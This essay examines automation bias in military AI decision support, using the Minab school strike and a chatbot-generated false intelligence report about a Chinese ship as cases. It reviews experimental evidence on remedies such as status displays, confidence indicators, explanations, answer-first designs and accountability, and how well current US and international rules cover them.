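Adding reviewers helps much less when they share a premise. If five people each have an independent 50 percent chance of noticing that a building is a school, all five will miss it only about 3 percent of the time. But if all five accept the building's label as a Guards facility, and one checks whether the law allows an attack on such a facility while another estimates the blast radius, they may each do their job correctly and still approve the strike.

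Specialists in preventing civilian harm would instead have started by asking who might be at the site. The Pentagon had cut these teams by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's own team from ten to one. None of these specialists reviewed the school. Such reviews had been routine in recent years but were not compulsory, and Bloomberg leaves open whether one would have prevented the attack.

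Pentagon investigators listed over-reliance on AI among the causes of the Iran school strike, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The expectation that Maven would flag old data is one kind of over-reliance. The published details do not show the other kind, in which reviewers disregard contrary evidence because the software recommends a target. A planner using a paper list from the same database would have seen the same wrong label. It would help to know whether the imagery specialists opened recent pictures of the site, and whether using Maven led them to open fewer.

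After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag contradictions or reasons not to attack. Central Command also added public data on where civilians are and made dozens of adjustments to Maven, which now uses AI to check what a building is for, according to 72news.ru, a Russian site that relays Bloomberg's reporting. In February, some staff wrongly assumed that such a check existed, and now it does in some form. When it misses a school, however, staff will have more reason than before to assume that no warning means the target has been cleared. Some defence officials have warned privately that a repeat of Minab is still quite likely.

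The Pentagon has not published its findings. The Straits Times reported in October that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months and that top officials intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. On 22 November, 72news.ru, relaying The Atlantic, reported that the causes were still officially unexplained. The UN mission has published its findings and concluded that the attack may have been a war crime (Yeung, 2026, *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*). The mission considered the failure to update and verify the information about the school worse than negligence. The US government rejects that assessment. The mission's findings concern legal responsibility, so the detailed account of how staff used Maven still depends on leaks.

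### The report on a Chinese ship

In Minab the error was already in the data the software received, whereas in the case of the Chinese ship a chatbot apparently introduced the error. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) first reported the ship incident for CNN, based on unnamed sources. Neither the Pentagon nor the command where the underlying intelligence originated responded to CNN.

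In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as components of a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report and circulated it. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely and learned how the analyst had produced it.

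Accounts of CNN's story differ on who combined the evidence. Ynetnews and Hindustan Times report that the chatbot merged public sources with secret intercepts, while The Indian Express reports that the analyst gave it both. An analyst who selected the intercepts had at least some chance to read them. If the chatbot retrieved them, the analyst may have seen only its conclusion, and would then have had to ask for the sources to check it.

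Keating calls the case an apparent textbook example of automation bias. This is plausible for the analyst, because accepting the chatbot's wrong identification would be a commission error. But CNN's sources do not say what evidence the analyst had or how long the analyst spent on it. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who did not question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

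Other people believed the report because it had a familiar format, which normally indicates that a trained person has weighed the sources. They apparently did not know that AI had helped to produce it, so automation bias does not explain their trust. The first check failed when the analyst accepted the identification, and the second failed when nobody traced the report to the manifest before it went out. The commanders who then planned the boarding had no more reason to doubt this report than any other.

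The last check caught the error, but Keating notes that CNN did not explain how. Only the Indian Express credits more experienced analysts with catching it. CNN also could not determine what the ship was carrying, so the description of the report as "entirely false" depends on a single source.

Officials had an unusually strong reason to recheck the report because they faced the prospect of boarding a Chinese ship by force. They would have much less reason to recheck a false report that only sent a drone to the wrong harbour, and later analysts might cite it as fact. One of CNN's sources said that similar AI errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community. The known cases probably overrepresent errors with serious consequences, since officials have more reason to recheck those.

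### Missing records

Investigators of the *Vincennes* shootdown had tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system. An equivalent record for a decision-support system would include what the software displayed, which sources the operator opened, how long the operator spent on them and whether the operator changed an earlier judgment. Records of who approved a target are not enough. The Minab strike had a documented chain of approvals, yet Military Times reported that the Pentagon had still not explained whether a human had verified the target's accuracy.

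The ship report apparently did not disclose that AI had been involved, and CNN could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. Both cases suggest that forces often fail to record whether and how AI shaped a decision. Without such a record, an operator who deferred to the software can later sincerely remember deciding independently, and one who barely looked at it can blame it for a mistake.

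Even complete records of the disasters would not show how often staff approved a wrong recommendation. To estimate that, investigators would have to examine a random sample of the campaign's targets, including strikes that nobody has questioned. Hegseth put the number of targets at more than 13,000, according to RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Claims Trump 'Kicked Their Teeth In' With 'Historic Military Victory'* (2026).

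## What reduces these problems

Unlike recent operations, controlled trials can show which remedies help, though most took place in simulators and many used students. Nearly every remedy also takes operators time, which staff with a long queue don't have.

The National Academies committee judged that people and AI will do better together than apart only if people can understand and predict the system, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions from its output and take control in time. Most remedies help with one or two of these conditions.

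### Informing instead of recommending

One solution to people following wrong recommendations is to use a status display, which describes the situation, instead of a command display, which tells the operator what to do. Crocoll and Coury (1990) compared the two in *Status or Recommendation*, using a simulated air-defence task. Wrong information did more harm when it came as a recommendation. Rovira and her co-authors later found the same pattern in their sensor-to-shooter experiment.

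Sarter and Schroeder tested the idea on pilots in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (2001). Ice on the wings and ice on the tailplane can both make an aircraft stall, but they call for roughly opposite responses, so a pilot who misjudges where the ice is can make things worse. Nine of the 27 commercial pilots in the study had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond.

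*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002), which Sarter co-wrote, describes the set-up in more detail. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tailplane and four without ice. The aid was right 70 percent of the time. Compared with having no aid, both displays improved pilots' performance when they were right and worsened it when they were wrong. Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information did the most harm with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

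At 70 percent reliability, an aid is worth having if the average harm when it is wrong is less than about 2.3 times the average benefit when it is right (0.7 / 0.3). A command display is less likely to meet that condition because its errors do more harm.

Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. But Bragg and colleagues thought a command display might be better in an emergency such as a stall, where the pilot has to act at once, and a status display where there is more time or a wrong action would have severe consequences. By that reasoning, a crew with an incoming missile might need a command display, while a staff planning several days of strikes would be better off with a status display.

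The main drawback of a status display is that people need time to reach their own decision. It also does not protect against bad data, such as the outdated label on the school in Minab.

Sometimes people and computers work better together when the person does less. Kahn (2025) points out in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because the computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck and manual corrections make a crash more likely. But a launch is a brief, standard event, and the Navy knows what a good one looks like, neither of which is true of choosing a target.

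### Automation that adapts to the operator

A fixed division of work between operator and system can leave the operator overloaded at some times and idle at others. Adaptive automation changes the division during the work, for example by taking over a task when the operator starts to fall behind.

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser, 2009) compared manual work with permanent and adaptive automation in a simulated reconnaissance mission. Participants identified targets from a drone, planned routes for a ground vehicle, answered messages and watched a map for changes. Some did everything by hand, some always had software that recognised targets, and some got that software only when they began to miss changes on the map. Both forms of automation reduced workload and improved situation awareness compared with manual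 work. The adaptive form reduced workload more than the permanent one and helped people notice more changes.

Adaptation can also work in the other direction, by returning a task to a person who has stopped paying attention. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, people supervised an automated engine monitor during a flight simulation and, as usual, missed many of its failures. The experimenters then had some of them do the monitoring by hand for ten minutes. After the automation took over again, these people caught significantly more of its failures than those who had used the automation throughout. The manual period is short, but a headquarters would have to make time for it during a shift.

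Despite these results, adaptive automation is a risky choice for target recognition in war. It gives the software more work when the operator is busiest, which is often when events are most unusual and the software is least reliable. The electricity supplier's anomaly detector, for instance, missed more problems when demand tripled. Frequent handovers can also cause mode confusion, since the operator has to remember which tasks the software is currently doing.

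Handovers also take time. In *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025) cite research on automated cars in which people needed about 27 seconds to recover from another task before they took over. Based on a review of 12 articles, they favour adaptive designs for reducing mental load, but they searched the literature in November 2022, so the review offers little evidence about newer AI.

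Busy operators may also benefit from alerts that don't use the screen. The icing researchers gave 24 pilots, in three groups, vibrating cues about when ice appeared, where it was and how severe it was. Bragg and colleagues thought the approach was promising because pilots' eyes were already fully occupied. A vibration can alert an analyst that a feed has stopped, but it can't convey much about whether a target is valid.

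### Showing how sure the system is

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a display that helps operators decide whether a system is correct at a given moment. Knowing that it is correct 70 percent of the time doesn't help them do this. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches with an icing aid based on a neural network. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw its confidence continually updated.

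Pilots with the live display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. When their first response didn't work, they were more likely to reverse it, so the display can help even after a pilot has followed bad advice.

An invented case shows where the gain can come from. Software labels 100 vehicles and gets 70 right. It has high confidence in 60 of the labels, of which 57 are right, and low confidence in the other 40, of which 13 are right. An analyst working alone would get 60 of the 100 right.

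| What the analyst does | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Ignores the software | 60 |
| Always follows the software | 70 |
| Follows it when it is confident, decides alone when it is not | 81 |

The last figure assumes that the analyst is also right on 60 percent of the 40 difficult vehicles (57 + 24 = 81). If haze makes those vehicles just as hard for the analyst, who then gets only 13 right, the score falls back to 70 and the display has not helped. The display could even do harm if its confidence figures are wrong for the local terrain.

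Changes in the system's performance are a further problem. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) argue in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* that people must be able to readjust their trust when performance fluctuates or other sources disagree with the AI. A live display supports this only if the system can detect that its performance is getting worse, and a successful decoy prevents it from doing so.

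### Showing the plan and the reasons

Most human-factors researchers use "transparency" to mean letting the operator see what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next. A widely used model divides transparency into three levels. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) illustrates the model with a robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers. The robot's display shows its current resources at the first level, its priorities at the second, and the expected effect on its future resources at the third. It also shows how uncertain these are.

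Mercado and colleagues tested levels of transparency in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission the software recommended a best plan and a second choice. Each participant used three versions of the software. One showed the plans, another added the reasoning, and a third also showed projected outcomes and uncertainty. Performance and trust rose with transparency, while workload and response time did not. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) reported similar results from tests of two interfaces, including one for managing a team of robotic vehicles. The interfaces' developers reported those results, however, so independent tests are stronger evidence.

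van de Merwe and colleagues searched more widely. They screened about 1,600 papers and kept 17 experiments, nine of them military. On the whole, transparency improved situation awareness and performance without adding to workload when people were responding to a system's proposals or supervising it. Targeting software involves both. The results varied between experiments, though, and two smaller reviews had found no consistent link between more transparency and better performance. One experiment in those reviews measured participants' pupils and found signs of a higher mental load.

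Uncertainty seems to be the hardest thing to show well. In a technical report, DST Group, the Australian defence research organisation, compared several experiments and found conflicting results. Information about uncertainty raised trust in one experiment but added nothing in another. It accompanied better usability ratings in Mercado's study but lowered them in a study by Stowers and colleagues. Higher trust is not necessarily an improvement, and an operator who dislikes seeing uncertainty may still make better decisions because of it.

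All 17 experiments date from before 2021. Most systems in this research could fairly directly describe their own plan, such as a route and the fuel it needed. A language model, however, can produce a plausible reason for nearly any conclusion, and that reason may not describe how the model reached it.

### Explanations

*Black Box Warfare* left open whether explanations help people catch a system's mistakes or only make them more likely to agree with it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission test questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further and made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

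Explanations worked better in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023). In five experiments, 731 people looked for the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. They followed fewer of its wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, so an explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking easy.

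This account also fits the difference between the two studies. People can see that a path drawn on a maze is wrong where it crosses a wall, but a reader given a highlighted phrase in a legal puzzle must still do most of the reasoning. For an analyst, the equivalent of the drawn path would be a link to the exact, dated image a label is based on. A paragraph explaining why the vehicle is probably a launcher takes longer to check and may be more persuasive.

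In a 2025 survey, Ziadeh and Knoche found conflicting results for almost every kind of AI explanation. Counterfactuals, which present evidence against the recommendation, made people spend more time considering it in some studies and only added to their workload in another. Model cards, which describe a system's training data and known biases, reduced automation bias in one study and had no effect in others.

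Part of the disagreement may come from who the users were. According to the survey, experts can judge the raw data themselves, so they rely less on explanations of single answers and more on knowing how the system works in general. An experienced imagery analyst may therefore need to know which terrain was missing from the training data more than why the software flagged a particular truck.

### Making people answer first

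An operator who has already reached a conclusion can compare it with the software's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, along with two other ways to interrupt quick agreement. The 199 participants chose ingredient swaps to cut the carbohydrates in a meal. In one version they decided before they saw the AI's suggestion, in another they had to ask for it, and in the third they had to wait for it.

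These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation. People who enjoy thinking hard benefited more than those who don't. But the designs also irritated people, and the versions that reduced overreliance most got the worst ratings. An army that lets users choose their own settings should therefore expect many of them to switch the safeguard off.

In the aircraft experiments, West Point cadets and civilians also identified each aircraft before receiving any advice. That may be one reason they followed wrong advice less often than the people who had a chatbot beside the puzzle. But the tasks differed too much for a direct comparison, and nobody in the aircraft experiments saw the advice first. Repeating the cadet test with the advice shown first would measure how the order affects future officers.

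Answering before seeing the software's output suits a task such as labelling a vehicle, which a person can do in seconds. It is much less suited to ranking 1,000 sites, because ranking them by hand would take as long as working without the software. A staff could answer first for a sample of the sites, or only on the judgment that matters most, such as what a building is used for.

### Training, accountability and a second person

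Warning people about automation bias is easy, but the evidence that it helps is weak. *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (Mosier et al., 2001) tested professional crews in a simulator and found that neither training about the bias nor on-screen prompts to verify the automation reduced errors. A related experiment with students found that such training reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

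Experiencing a system's failures works better than being told about them. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with software that diagnosed faults. Those who encountered wrong diagnoses during training later checked the software's advice significantly more thoroughly than the others, though still not completely. The participants used the system only briefly, so it is unknown whether the effect would last through months of correct output. A unit could renew the effect by planting known errors in exercises, provided that nobody could mistake them for real targets.

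Adding a second person did not improve safety. Mosier's crews made the same kinds of errors as pilots flying alone, and the student experiment also found no advantage for pairs. Both members of a crew see the same display, so the second person tends to repeat the first one's mistake, much as the reviewers in the Minab strike inherited a wrong label. A second reviewer would probably help more if they examined the raw images without seeing the software's answer or their colleague's, but this would take nearly as much labour as a second full review.

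The evidence for accountability is better, at least among students. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told some participants that they would have to justify their performance. Those accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer omission and commission errors. What people are accountable for matters, and a commander who asks each morning how many targets a cell has approved is holding it accountable for speed rather than accuracy.

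More recent chatbot experiments by Shaw and Nave had similar results. People who received pay and immediate feedback rejected about twice as large a share of the wrong answers. To give analysts such feedback, someone would have to find out what was at past targets and tell the analyst who approved them.

Yee-Kuang Heng, who writes about decisions to go to war, argues that institutions can also help. He says governments should combine education about AI with people whose job is to challenge assumptions, and with audit trails and partner agencies that can catch errors. He doesn't support this with a trial, but it is plausible given the ship report, in which a later check caught an error that the first analyst had accepted.

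The obvious remedy for fading skills is practice without the tool. Experience also matters in Saghafian and colleagues' review, which cites a study of remote ship monitoring where skilled operators were better at avoiding unnecessary interventions and coping with several alarms. If software triples an analyst's output, working by hand one day in 20 reduces that output by about 3 percent (58 units of work instead of 60). The ten-minute spell of manual monitoring suggests that even short practice can restore attention, but it doesn't show how much practice is needed to maintain an analyst's judgment.

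### Enough people for the volume

None of these remedies survives a queue that leaves 20 seconds for each decision. The number of reviewers a team needs follows from the utilisation formula:

reviewers = recommendations per hour × hours per review / highest acceptable utilisation

The hypothetical team that spends 10 minutes on each of 12 recommendations an hour needs three people to stay below 70 percent utilisation. It needs six for 24 recommendations an hour. If each reviewer also spends 3 minutes on an independent answer before seeing the software's, the team needs four people for the original 12. If a team adds a remedy without adding people or cutting the number of recommendations, something else gets less attention.

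A commander can also keep the same number of people and limit how many recommendations they receive. This wastes some of the software's capacity, which is hard to defend during an offensive. But people who approve recommendations they have no time to examine are relying on the software's accuracy alone, and a force that accepts this should make that decision openly.

### What the rules require

The current version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapons' interfaces must be understandable to trained operators and show the system's status. Training must cover what the system can and can't do under realistic conditions.

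Kahn thinks that simply putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. She describes the directive's wording on human judgment as deliberately broad enough to cover the full range of systems in which militaries might use AI. This is compatible with Rosen and Anderson-Samways' point that the directive leaves out decision support, because the principle of human judgment could apply to a target list even though the detailed duties concern weapons. The law of war still requires forces to take feasible steps to verify a target, whatever tool they use, but it doesn't prescribe an interface or a training course.

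Two international texts mention automation bias by name, and neither is legally binding. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023) by October 2024. As Kahn and colleagues quote it, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration refers to military AI capabilities in general, so it can cover decision support. The second text, a May 2025 negotiating draft from the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, would have states "implement measures to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias".

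A state could satisfy the Declaration's clause with a lecture, which resembles the kind of training that made no difference to Mosier's aircrews. The tested remedies compare with the three texts as follows:

| Tested remedy | Nearest provision | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with system failures | Training on capabilities and limits (Directive, Declaration) | Any requirement that trainees meet wrong recommendations |
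| Live confidence and transparent plans | Feedback on system status (Directive, weapons only) | Confidence in each answer, and any duty for decision support |
| Accountability for accuracy | Human judgment and responsibility in general | Regular review of how accurate an operator's approvals are |
| Answering before seeing the advice | None specific | The whole remedy |
| Informing instead of recommending | None specific | The whole remedy |
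| Automation that adapts to workload | None specific | The whole remedy |

The texts also set no limit on how many recommendations one person may review in an hour. Civil aviation regulators have long limited pilots' flying hours, so a workload rule would not be a new kind of regulation.

Civilian law goes somewhat further. As Saghafian and colleagues summarise it, the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to understand the systems' limits, avoid over-relying on them and stop them when necessary. But the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

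The US debate has moved towards testing in 2026. The defence authorisation act for that fiscal year provides for a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. If the framework covers only the models themselves, it will miss the effects measured in all the trials above, because those effects appear only when people use the system.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 to cover decision support. Their proposals include a named person accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets, logs, readable traces of the system's reasoning, legal reviews, and training for commanders as well as operators. The evidence on accountability supports naming a person, if that person has to answer for accuracy and has time to check. Logs would supply the records that investigators lacked after Minab. Reasoning traces are less certain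 to help operators, because they are a form of explanation and could make wrong targets more convincing.

They would also require operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting cycle. If that meant three 10-minute reviews per target, the hypothetical team would need nine people instead of three to handle 12 targets an hour. Without the extra people, operators would hurriedly approve each target three times instead of once.
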